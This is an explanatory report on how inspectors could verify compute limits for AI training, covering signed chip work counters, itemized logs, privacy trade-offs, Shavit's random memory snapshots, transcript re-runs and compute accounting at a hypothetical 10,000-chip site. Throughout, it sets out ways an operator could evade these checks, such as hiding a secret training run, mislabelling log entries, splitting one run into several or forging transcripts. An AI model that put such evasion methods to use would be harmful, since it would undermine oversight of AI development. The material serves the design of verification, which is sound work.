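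The researchers also filled 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data and had the GPU compute an answer from it at unpredictable times. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory rather than the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) was too large to fit alongside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

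These results suggest that timing can reveal roughly how busy a GPU is and how much memory a model needs. They don't show how often an auditor would be wrong, because the researchers compared distributions of response times without setting thresholds or calculating error rates. The researchers also didn't try to identify a model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers.

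An itemized log directly discloses part of a model's architecture if each entry lists the sizes of the matrices that a kernel multiplied, because those sizes depend on the dimensions of the model's layers. The log can omit the sizes if the chip's own meter supplies the number of operations.

The table shows what an auditor could learn from different records, starting with the least detailed.

| Record | What it contains | What an informed auditor could infer |
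|---|---|---|
| One total per year | The chip's work that year | How heavily the operator uses its chips |
| Separate totals by number format | Work in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit numbers | Whether the operator has switched to shorter formats |
| Hourly totals | The pattern of work over the day | When large runs start, stop and fail |
| Log of jobs | Names, times and work | How many experiments the operator runs, and how large they are |
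| Log of kernels | Each step of the calculation | Much of the model's architecture and the methods used to train it |
| Hashes of input data | A fingerprint of each file | Whether the operator used a file that the auditor also has |

A counter that keeps a separate total for each number format reveals more than one that keeps a single total. For example, it could suggest that a company had learned to train well with 8-bit numbers, which the company might not want its competitors to know.

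### Why companies and states object to detailed records

O'Gara and colleagues discuss several objections to reporting what AI chips do. One is that companies worry about trade secrets, which thieves could also steal from a regulator's copy of the data. This objection is much stronger against kernel logs than against totals, although a total could also help a competitor estimate the size of an unreleased model.

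States have a similar concern about military computing. An agreement between rivals would probably have to cover military chips, because otherwise either side could move prohibited work onto them. But computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and a channel that reports on it could make spying easier. Even a monthly total could show that a military data center had suddenly become busier.

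Leaks could also speed up a race between developers. A competitor might copy a leaked breakthrough, or work faster after learning that its lead was small. Fear of leaks could have the same effect, since a developer that expects to lose its secrets has a reason to use them quickly. But O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable evidence of compliance could reduce the pressure to race, because developers would no longer have to assume that their competitors were cheating. The best record for reducing that pressure would show that a rival was obeying the rules without revealing its research progress.

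The last objection is about surveillance. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, whose hardware backdoor let government agencies listen to phone calls once they had established their authority to do so. Worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. A work counter is far less intrusive because it contains no messages or data. A detailed log is closer to the Clipper chip, especially if it identifies the files that people process. But governments already have many other digital surveillance tools, and it is unclear how much power these logs would add.

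One way to limit what auditors learn is to monitor fewer chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs, for example, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only rules for thousands of AI chips running for several months. This would protect most individuals and small companies, but not the largest developers, whose secrets are probably the most valuable.

### Keeping the log closed

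Since the signed heads stop the operator from rewriting the log, the entries can stay private. The rules can require the operator to disclose them only after an incident, such as a serious accident or a credible whistleblower report. This fits O'Gara and colleagues' recommendation that data should ideally leave a chip only with the knowledge and consent of the chip's owner or operator.

Auditors who open the log only after a visible incident could miss violations that don't cause one. For example, an operator could secretly train a model above a legal limit without giving anyone a reason to open the log. The rules would also need a penalty for refusing to open it, since an operator with something to hide wouldn't consent.

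Hashes alone may not keep the entries secret, however. Suppose an hourly entry contains the time, the chip's identity and the work in units of 10^16 FLOP. The inspector can predict everything except the amount of work, which has only 361 possible values at a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. The inspector could quickly hash all 361 versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the chip can add 16 random bytes to each entry, which the operator reveals only when opening that entry. This would add about 140 KB per year to an hourly log.

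If a chip writes one log entry per event, the signed sequence counter also reveals how many events occurred. Writing entries at fixed intervals avoids this, because the inspector already knows how many to expect.

An operator might also accept handing over its entries after a delay of 180 days, if most of its secrets would be out of date by then. But 4,000 of the imaginary chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so the inspector would receive the first day's entries 80 days after the run had ended. That might be soon enough to impose a fine, but it would be too late to stop the run. Military secrets may also stay sensitive for much longer than commercial ones.

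The operator could also open individual entries that the inspector chooses at random. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips claims that 4,000 of them sat idle for 100 days, when it actually used them for a secret training run. Those chips' entries make up 4 percent of the hourly log. If the inspector checks 100 random entries, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.96^100, or about 1.7 percent. The inspector would see only 100 of the 240 million entries. This works less well for small violations. If only 0.01 percent of the entries were false, the inspector would miss them all 99 percent of the time.

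### Analysis inside a sealed device

The inspector may not need to see any entries if a trusted device can check them. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor would automatically check compliance with the agreed rules, so the operator wouldn't have to share details of its models. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run, the device could add up the work of each run and report only whether any run had exceeded the limit.

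Molina-Markham and colleagues outlined a similar system for electricity. Their meter would calculate a household's bill from detailed readings, then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove to the company that the amount was correct without revealing the readings.

The operator needs to know that a sealed device has no hidden way to send out secrets, and the inspector needs to know that it applies the agreed rule. Petrie and Aarne would make the design open source, let outsiders verify it, and accept updates only if enough of the parties approve.

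It is also unclear how much data the device would need to access. O'Gara and colleagues say performance counters might be enough to identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but the device might instead need to inspect the chip's memory. A flaw in the device could leak more if the device had more access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers having AI chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. It rates this as the most transparent of the approaches it compares, but warns of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as untrusted suppliers.

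Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector may ask any question. An inspector who asks whether a run used more than a certain amount of computation, and halves the remaining range with each question, would identify one value out of about a million in 20 questions. The parties should therefore agree on the questions in advance.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips could enforce rules themselves by blocking prohibited work. This would reduce the need for reports, but whoever sets the rules would gain the power to stop an operator's chips. To limit that power, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

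### Making a counter less revealing

A work counter has no entries to hide, but its operator can still ask for limits on the readings. The simplest limit is a minimum interval between readings. For example, the chip could sign at most one reading a month, measured by its own record of powered-up time, so that the inspector would not see a daily pattern.

With monthly instead of daily readings, the inspector would also find out about violations later. If 100,000 chips worked on a single model at the imaginary chip's pace, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in four days, and the next reading might be almost four weeks away. Cheaters would have more reason to restore an old copy of the chip's memory, because doing so could hide up to a month's work instead of a day's.

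Rounding hides short events without delaying the readings. Suppose the chip rounds its total down to a multiple of 10^18 FLOP before signing it. During run B, an inspector who read the counter every minute would see the total rise at 14:55, 15:37 and 16:19. The inspector could still estimate the chip's pace from the roughly 42-minute gaps, but would no longer see that the run began at 14:30. With steps of 10^20 FLOP, the total would rise only about once every four days.

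The chip should round its lifetime total rather than each day's work, so that the operator can never hide more than one rounding step per chip, however many readings the inspector takes. With 100,000 chips and steps of 10^18 FLOP, an operator could hide at most 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of the EU threshold. With steps of 10^20 FLOP, it could hide up to 10^25 FLOP, enough for a whole training run at the threshold. To hide that much, the operator would have to stop every chip just below its next step, which it could try to do because it controls the workload.

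The inspector could also receive only one total for all of an operator's chips. This would hide which chips worked on what, although frequent readings would still show when a large run started or stopped. The chips' readings must be added up without being disclosed, either by a sealed device or through cryptographic commitments whose sum the operator can open. Molina-Markham and colleagues proposed a different kind of grouping for electricity, in which a neighborhood gateway passes on each reading and its time but not which home it came from.

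A fleet-wide total makes it harder to notice a problem with a single chip. If one meter out of 100,000 stopped working, the total would fall by only about 0.001 percent. The total could also hide a secret training run. In 100 days, 100,000 chips at the imaginary chip's pace would do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would make up only 4 percent of the total. An operator could easily attribute that much extra work to a busy season for its customers. Readings from individual chips could reveal 4,000 chips working at a training pace for the whole period.

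## What inspectors can reconstruct afterwards

A site has 10,000 AI chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. An inspector reads all the work counters twice, 90 days apart, and finds that the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak on average:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The operator says it used all the chips to train one model for the first 26 days and to answer users' requests for the other 64. The declared training run comes to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. But the counters would show the same total if the operator had instead secretly trained a single model for all 90 days.

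| Work (10^25 FLOP) | The operator's account | One secret run |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Answering users | 2.2 | 0 |
| Total on the counters | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The inspector would have reason to ask about a 40 percent rate for answering users, because the imaginary chip ran at only 10 percent. At that lower rate, the 64 days would have added about 0.55 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10^25. But the high rate doesn't prove anything, since an operator that handles requests in large batches could plausibly reach 40 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the utilization of AI chips anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the hardware, the software and the kind of work.

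To find out which account is true, the inspector needs to know more than the amount of work.

| Question | From the work counters | From an itemized log | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much work? | Each chip's total | The same total, if the chip's meter fills in each entry | A complete list of chips |
| When? | The average between readings | The time of each entry | A trustworthy clock |
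| Which chips worked together? | Hints from chips that pause together | The data that chips exchanged, if the entries include it | An inspection of the site's network |
| Training or answering users? | Very little | The operator's label, or the pattern of kernels | Access to the code, or limits on the network |
| Which model? | Nothing | The operator's label, or a hash of the model in memory | Training records, and a re-run of part of the work |

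### From a total to groups of chips

Even daily readings wouldn't help the inspector much here, because the chips average 40 percent every day in both accounts. Hourly totals would be more useful, because demand from users usually falls at night while a training run continues at the same pace. If the work stayed level around the clock for the last 64 days, the operator would have to explain why. It might say it fills the quiet hours with large jobs for business customers.

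Shared pauses are another clue. If all 10,000 chips still stopped together on day 60, they were probably training one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficient inference (running a finished model) needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips, whereas large training runs link thousands.

A log could show these groups directly if each entry recorded which other chips the chip exchanged data with, and how much. If the operator's account were true, the log would show the single group of 10,000 chips splitting into many small ones after day 26. The chips would have to identify each other cryptographically, because the operator's software could otherwise supply false addresses. An operator could stagger the pauses to confuse an inspector who had only counter readings, but training a model on 10,000 chips without exchanging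 data between them would be much harder.

### Training or inference

A training step consists of a forward pass, in which the model processes data, and a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's parameters. Inference needs only forward passes. A detailed kernel log should therefore reveal training, although the operator could give its kernels misleading names. A job log is much weaker evidence, because the operator supplies its labels.

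Software can also try to recognize training from outside signs such as power use, network traffic and the activity of the chips' cores. Ansari reports that classifiers using such measurements have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. But these results apply to cooperative cloud customers. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a training run uses several cloud providers.

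Even if the operator disguises nothing, a classifier that is 95 percent accurate may not be good enough. Suppose the operator's account is true, and the classifier wrongly labels 5 percent of the 640,000 chip-days of inference as training. Those 32,000 chip-days represent 0.11 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding them to the declared run would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, and an honest operator would appear to have crossed the threshold.

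A dishonest operator could make training look like inference, but the training would be less efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state that wants to cheat could afford a 20 percent increase in cost. An increase of that size would add about 18 days to the secret run.

One countermeasure is to give the inspector temporary access to the code. While the operator runs its usual inference jobs, the inspector reads the code to confirm what the jobs are and records the chips' power use and network traffic. Later, the inspector only has to check whether new measurements match the recorded ones, and looks at the code again if they don't. This trains the classifier on data from the operator's own chips and software rather than someone else's. But the inspector has to be sure that the code they read is the code that is running, and each major software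 update requires another visit.

Limits on the network may be more reliable. The inspector could have the chips divided into pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod but only slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry users' text but not the constant exchange of updates that large-scale training normally requires. At its peak rate, one pod can do 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the EU threshold.

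The operator could have used such limits to support its account by training the declared model on 2,900 chips with a fast network and putting the other 7,100 into pods. After 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the counters on the 2,900 chips would add up to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector could tell without a log that no run confined to those chips had used more than that.

Pods might be too slow for services that handle images or video. Training methods that need less communication are also improving. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, but the limits would have to become stricter as the methods improved.

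### The threshold belongs to a model

Even if the inspector could prove that 7,100 chips did nothing but inference, some of their work might count as training. The EU threshold applies to all the compute that went into one model, while a work counter covers only one chip. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the rules for adding up a model's compute.

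As a general rule, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions. The result differs from a chip's count in both directions:

| Work | On this site's counters? | In the model's training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes that update the model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data with an AI model | Yes | Yes |
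| Earlier training of the model's starting weights at another site | No | Yes |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Yes | No |
| Testing the finished model | Yes | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | Yes | No |
| Training a different model that teaches this one | Yes | No |
| Answering users | Yes | No |

The second row is difficult for an inspector because a chip that writes text for training does the same kind of work as a chip that writes answers for users. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the trained model's total. In the 10,000-chip case, if a tenth of the work supposedly done for users had produced private training data for the declared model, it would add 0.22 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the model's total to 1.12 × 10^25, even though the chips were doing inference.

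The Commission allows two ways of estimating the total. The hardware-based method is the same multiplication that cloud providers would use, of chips (N), seconds (L), peak rate (H) and utilization (U):

C = N · L · H · U

The operator's 26 days of training come to 10,000 × 2,246,400 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

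C ≈ 6 · P · D

A model with 300 billion parameters (P) and 5 trillion training tokens (D) would also come to 0.9 × 10^25. Training the same model on 17.3 trillion tokens would have used 3.1 × 10^25. The formula is therefore only as reliable as the operator's figures for P and D, neither of which appears on a work counter.

Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A provider could therefore declare 0.9 × 10^25 operations for a model that used up to 1.17 × 10^25 without breaking the accuracy rule. All operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so an inspector with a separate total for each number format should add the totals without weighting them.

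### Shavit's log of random snapshots

To find out which model the chips were working on, the inspector needs evidence of the model itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a very sparse log for this purpose. It records occasional snapshots of the chip's memory, and the operator must be able to explain each one.

A large model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, don't fit in one chip's memory, so the operator splits them into parts called shards and gives one to each chip. The chips update their shards after every training step. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers whose exact values depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, so the method can use it as a fingerprint of the run.

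The log works like this:

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware briefly stops the chip.
2. The firmware copies the shard to the operator's storage and computes its hash.
3. The chip keeps the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and waits for a receipt before it resumes work.
4. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run. This contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and copies of the full model from various points in the run, called checkpoints.
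5. The inspector later picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
6. For each hash, the operator has to provide a transcript that leads to the matching shard.

The snapshots have to happen at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. Shavit assumes an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. Over 90 days, each chip would save about nine snapshots, and their hashes would take up less than 300 bytes.

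The snapshots themselves are much larger. If each one contained the full 80 GB of an H100's memory, the site would have to store about 7,200 TB, though the weights usually fill only part of the memory. One of the site's 10,000 chips would stop every 86 seconds. Copying 80 GB at 128 GB per second takes about 0.6 seconds. If all the chips had to wait each time, the run would lose roughly ten minutes a day, or 0.7 percent of its time.

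The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between programs. If the operator could specify any location, it could leave a harmless model there and train another one elsewhere in memory. Shavit suggests recording the claimed location together with the running code, so that an inspector can later check one against the other.

### Checking the transcript

A transcript could be false, so an inspector has to test it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit adapts an existing method called proof-of-learning. The inspector chooses a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one in each pair, and repeats only the training steps between them. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint but usually won't be identical, because tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers build up over time.

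The operator wouldn't want to show the inspector its data and weights, so it would initially hand over only hashes of the transcript. The re-run would take place in a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster would confirm that the operator's files match the hashes, repeat the chosen steps, compare the result with the snapshot, and report only whether the checks succeeded. It could also check the model's total compute or how it performs on an agreed test.

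Partial re-runs still require a lot of hardware. One percent of the declared run is 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take a trusted cluster of 100 of the site's chips 26 days at 40 percent utilization.

By day 60, the secret model would have used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For a snapshot from that day, the operator of the secret run would have to provide either a true transcript, which would show that the model had passed the threshold, or a false one, which would have to pass the re-run.

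If the operator's account is true, its chips should hold finished models after day 26. Weights change throughout training but stay fixed during inference, so as long as a chip kept serving the same shard, its snapshots would all have the same hash. An inspector could check this without seeing any weights, although the operator would still have to show where the finished model came from.

### How many chips to inspect

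Because one snapshot can expose a whole run, the inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. Shavit calculates the sample size as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · (T_m / T)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of T_m days, and p is the desired probability of catching the run. H is the compute threshold, a is the most FLOP a chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the operator has, and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction H / (a·T·C) is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could have done the run in T days. The term with e is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period.

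Suppose the inspector visits the 10,000-chip site every 30 days and wants a 90 percent chance of catching a 90-day run. At the peak rate, 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1,286 chips, or 12.9 percent of the site. A chip has a 95 percent chance of saving a snapshot in 30 days. Each inspected chip therefore has a 12.2 percent chance of exposing the run, and the inspector needs to examine about six chips per visit.

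The secret run would be even easier to catch because it used every chip. It passed 10^25 FLOP on day 29, and each chip had a 99.8 percent chance of saving at least one snapshot in the following 61 days.

The formula applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold proves nothing. An inspector who wants to catch runs that barely exceed 10^25 has to set H to half that number.

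Shavit gives the number of chips that inspectors would need to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days. The number is for chips that have the H100's peak rate and save 0.1 snapshots a day.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
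| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

A bigger run requires fewer inspections because it leaves snapshots on more chips. These figures are slightly too high when a run uses much of the stockpile. For the largest model and 100,000 chips, the full formula gives about 45 inspections instead of 60.

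An operator wouldn't gain much by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that making a run even 100 times as long reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because inspectors have more opportunities to detect a longer run. Several operators could each contribute a few chips to a joint run, however, so inspectors would have to treat all their chips as one stockpile. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Ten times as many chips would require 2,320 inspectors.

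### What has changed since 2023

Shavit left open the hardest problem, which is how to reject false transcripts. Nobody had a proven method for this, and it is particularly difficult when the operator is willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes two tests for the transcript of a declared run. The transcript is faithful if repeating its steps gives the declared results. It is unique if the operator had no practical way to produce a faithful transcript without doing the declared run. Partial re-runs test only whether the transcript is faithful.

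For uniqueness, it draws on experiments by Choi and colleagues (2023). They proposed randomizing the starting weights and the order of the training data in a way that the inspector can check. This makes it much harder to choose data that steer a model towards a particular result. They also used models' tendency to memorize their most recent training data. If a checkpoint shows no sign of having memorized the data listed just before it in the transcript, the transcript is probably false.

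Another kind of forgery joins pieces of different runs. Each piece would pass a re-run, and a random sample would probably miss the few joints between them. The inspector therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

An operator could also submit dishonest code, such as a "training" program that reads finished weights hidden in its data and copies them into the model. The inspector could require the code to follow the normal structure of training, and could replace the part that calculates the updates with a version known to be correct. The experiments so far have been limited, and these defenses might not stop a new type of attack.

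The same approach now extends to inference, so the inspector can use it to check the operator's claim that 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP went to users. The inspector can repeat a random sample of requests and compare the answers with the originals. This works best if repeating a request gives exactly the same answer. Floating-point results can differ slightly when a chip adds numbers in a different order, but whole-number arithmetic avoids this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the requests would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them.

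In April 2026, Ansari still listed proof of training among the mechanisms that need more research and development, so inspectors can't yet rely on a snapshot log to identify a model if the operator is determined to mislead them.

### One run declared as several

The secret run's operator could declare all the training but split it into four runs of 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP, each starting where the previous one ended. The declared amounts of work would be correct, the re-runs would succeed, and every declared run would be below the threshold.

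Shavit's solution is to require every run to start from random weights that the operator generates from a short seed with a known method. The inspector can generate the same weights and check that they match. Weights that have already been trained for three months can't pass this test.

A strict version of the rule would also forbid fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model. To allow it, each transcript could list either a random seed or the earlier transcript whose final weights it starts from. The inspector would follow these links back to the first training run and add up the compute. The European Commission's method gives the same total, because it includes the training behind any weights that a provider reuses.

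Operators could also train several models in parallel and then average their weights. The Commission counts the training of all of them, but an inspector couldn't tell from snapshots of the separate runs that the operator planned to combine the models. The inspector would need to trace the finished model back to the models it was made from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a check that would help, which requires every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history.

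Shavit also suggests that the operator commit to its settings and training data before a run starts, by having the chip log a hash of them. The operator doesn't yet know which weights a later snapshot will contain, so it can't design a false transcript around them. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during the run.

### Accounting for all the work

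Re-running a declared job can confirm that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Compute accounting checks for other work by comparing the verified jobs with everything the chips did. Compute is easier to track this way than most other AI resources, because datasets and algorithms take up little physical space and cooling water has many other uses.

Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which makes it harder to compare the work an operator declares with the work its chips performed. Developers often discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, and have the chip recalculate them for the backward pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

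At the same ratio, the declared run of 0.9 × 10^25 would add 1.35 × 10^25 to the site's counters. The Commission's guidelines count only the lower figure because they exclude this kind of repetition. If an inspector automatically allowed an extra 50 percent, the operator could repeat nothing, train the model to 1.35 × 10^25 and still declare 0.9 × 10^25.

Fifty percent is also a generous allowance. The forward pass takes about a third of the operations in a training step, so repeating all of it once adds only about 33 percent. The inspector could measure the ratio while re-running part of the job in the trusted cluster, rather than accept a standard figure.

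*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to do compute accounting with sensors outside the chips. These methods show what an inspector has to estimate without a trustworthy work counter.

An inspector could count the hours the chips were active and assume the declared jobs ran very efficiently. At an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the declared training run would account for 5.0 million chip-hours. The run actually took 6.25 million at 40 percent, so an honest operator could not account for the remaining 1.25 million. If the inspector assumed 40 percent instead, an operator that secretly reached 50 percent could hide other work in a fifth of the chip-hours attributed to the run.

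The inspector could also use the chips' power use to estimate how many operations they performed, and limit the ratio of that number to the number the job requires. The strictest limit would ban recomputation. This would make training considerably less efficient but would hardly affect inference, which doesn't normally repeat calculations.

The remaining method is to compare each chip's pattern of power use and network traffic with the pattern expected from a verified job. Inspectors treat chip-hours that fit the expected pattern as explained. An operator might get around this by finding a faster way to do the declared job while keeping the outward pattern the same.

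A signed work counter would give the inspector an exact count of total operations instead of an estimate. The inspector would still have to verify how much work each declared job required, and could then treat any unexplained work as a possible hidden run.

In the 10,000-chip case, the operator could probably cheat most easily by exaggerating the 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for serving users. It could list the same requests several times, so the inspector should look for duplicates. It could also use a shortcut to predict the model's answers without running the whole model, which would be harder if the inspector asked for intermediate results as well as answers. Or it could submit a program full of unnecessary calculations, claim credit for all of them, and skip them when it runs the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as the hardest of the three to detect, because the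 inspector has to recognize which parts of an unfamiliar program serve no purpose.

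## Records that join a running total to an itemized log

A chip that keeps both records can sign them together. A joint reading contains the chip's identity, the inspector's nonce, the work total, the number of log entries and the head of the log. The operator stores the entries, so the joint reading is only 40 bytes longer than a reading of the work counter alone.

The inspector first checks the new entries against the signed head and the sequence counter, then adds up the work in them and subtracts it from the rise in the work total. Whatever remains is the residual, R. If C_1 and C_2 are the two totals and w_i is the work in entry i, then

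R = (C_2 − C_1) − Σ w_i

For the imaginary chip's day, both figures are 25.14 × 10^18 FLOP and the residual is zero. If a disk error destroyed entries 15 and 16, the other eighteen would add up to 22.08 × 10^18 FLOP, leaving a residual of 3.06 × 10^18. That is a third of the work the inspector would have to assume for the same gap at the peak rate.

If the chip's meter fills in every entry, the residual consists of work whose entries were lost and work that belongs to no declared job, such as hardware tests. If the operator's software supplies the amounts, the residual also includes any work the software understated.

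The chip should close its current log entry before it signs. Otherwise, if each chip logged a whole training run as a single entry, an inspector who visited the 10,000-chip site on day 20 of the run would find 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP without an entry.

### How much a residual can hide

The counters at the 10,000-chip site rose by 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose the log entries account for 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with 0.9 × 10^25 for training the declared model and 2.0 × 10^25 for answering users. The residual is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the entries are true, nobody can have used those chips to train a separate hidden model with 10^25 FLOP in that period.

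But the declared model is only 1 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so half of the residual would be enough to push it over. The inspector therefore has to compare the residual both with the threshold and with the amount by which each declared model falls below it.

Residuals also add up. Five sites like this one would together leave 10^25 FLOP unexplained in 90 days, and a single site would do so in 15 months. An operator can save a half-trained model and resume training it later or at another site, so the inspector needs a running account of the residuals at all of the operator's sites.

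A tolerance expressed as a percentage becomes too generous as the number of chips grows. The table assumes 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

| Chips | Total work (FLOP) | Residual at 6.5 percent (FLOP) | Share equal to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 32 percent |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 0.32 percent |

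A running total of residuals will eventually cause problems for honest operators too. With 100,000 chips and a 1 percent residual, an operator would accumulate a residual of more than 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. The rules could let residuals expire after a couple of years, since a model trained that slowly would probably be out of date.

The inspector can learn more by calculating a residual for each chip. At this site, the total residual equals the full-time work of about 640 chips. Lost entries and hardware tests should be scattered across the site, so 640 chips with no explained work would look suspicious. An operator could avoid this by spreading a hidden run over all 10,000 chips for about 93 minutes a day, but the inspector might then see the daily pattern in hourly totals.

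The inspector should also examine chips whose entries add up to more work than their counters show. These negative residuals shouldn't cancel positive ones, because an operator could exaggerate the work on some chips to cover hidden work on others.

### Entries with false labels

An operator can reduce the residual to zero by logging hidden work under a false label. The most work that can be hidden is therefore the residual plus the work in mislabelled entries, and subtracting the logged work from the running total reveals only the residual.

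It does force the operator to falsify more of the log, though. To hide a separate run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, the operator could use the residual for 0.2 × 10^25 but would have to mislabel the other 0.8 × 10^25, which is 40 percent of the work logged as done for users. Suppose the inspector picks entries at random, with probability proportional to their work, and tests them by repeating some of the requests. A perfect test of ten entries would miss the fraud 0.6 percent of the time. If the test recognized half of the false entries, the inspector would need to test 21 to bring the chance of missing the fraud below 1 percent.

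The inspector must check more entries to find a smaller lie. If the residual were zero and the operator wanted to add only 1 × 10^24 FLOP to the declared model, it would have to mislabel 5 percent of the work for users. The inspector would then need to check 90 entries with the perfect test or 182 with the weaker one.

Petrie and Aarne propose a log that would be harder to falsify. The operator's software declares each mathematical operation and the blocks of data it uses, before or while the chip performs it. The guarantee processor then recalculates a random part of each result and compares it with the chip's answer. They consider this the most significant advance a research project could make on checking rules, but say it needs a lot of work before anyone could deploy it.

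They also suggest running improved detection software on old logs. An operator that can evade today's software can't know what next year's version will detect, and the signed heads prevent the operator from rewriting the entries in the meantime. This might deter an operator that fears being caught, but it would be less useful against one that plans to break the rules openly once its model is ready.

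The comparison can fail to detect a faulty meter if the same meter supplies both the total and the entries. If that meter misses 30 percent of the work, both figures will be 30 percent too low and the residual will still be zero.

### Totals written into the chain

In a simpler design, the chip logs its lifetime work total every hour, and the inspector subtracts each total from the next to get the work done in between.

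This makes the log more tolerant of lost entries. The imaginary chip's total was 9,324.40 × 10^18 FLOP at 14:00 and 9,327.46 × 10^18 at 17:00. If the entries for 15:00 and 16:00 disappear, the inspector still knows that the chip did 3.06 × 10^18 FLOP in those three hours. If each entry recorded only that hour's work, the inspector would have to recover the missing amount from the signed totals, which might be months apart.

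Interval totals also allow a detailed record without frequent inspections. The inspector can visit once a year, and the operator can keep the hourly figures private unless the inspector has a reason to examine them.

These entries need no labels from the operator, so the operator can't mislabel them. But they don't record what the work was for, and without job entries there is nothing to subtract from the total. A practical log would probably contain both kinds of entry.

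### Separate totals for different kinds of work

The chip could instead split its total into several counters and sign them all. Separate totals for each number format would help reveal secret training if the declared model was trained in 16-bit numbers and run for users in 8-bit ones. At the 10,000-chip site, the inspector would expect 0.9 × 10^25 16-bit operations, and a secret 16-bit run of 3.1 × 10^25 would push the total far above that. But an operator that could train in 8-bit numbers would avoid detection this way, so a 16-bit total that matches the expected figure is weak evidence that no secret training took place.

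A count of the data leaving each server may be more useful. Suppose the declared model has 300 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens in each step, so the run takes 1.25 million steps. Operators usually train several copies of a model side by side, and after each step every copy shares its updates with the others. At two bytes per parameter, each copy shares about 600 GB per step, or about 750,000 TB over the whole run.

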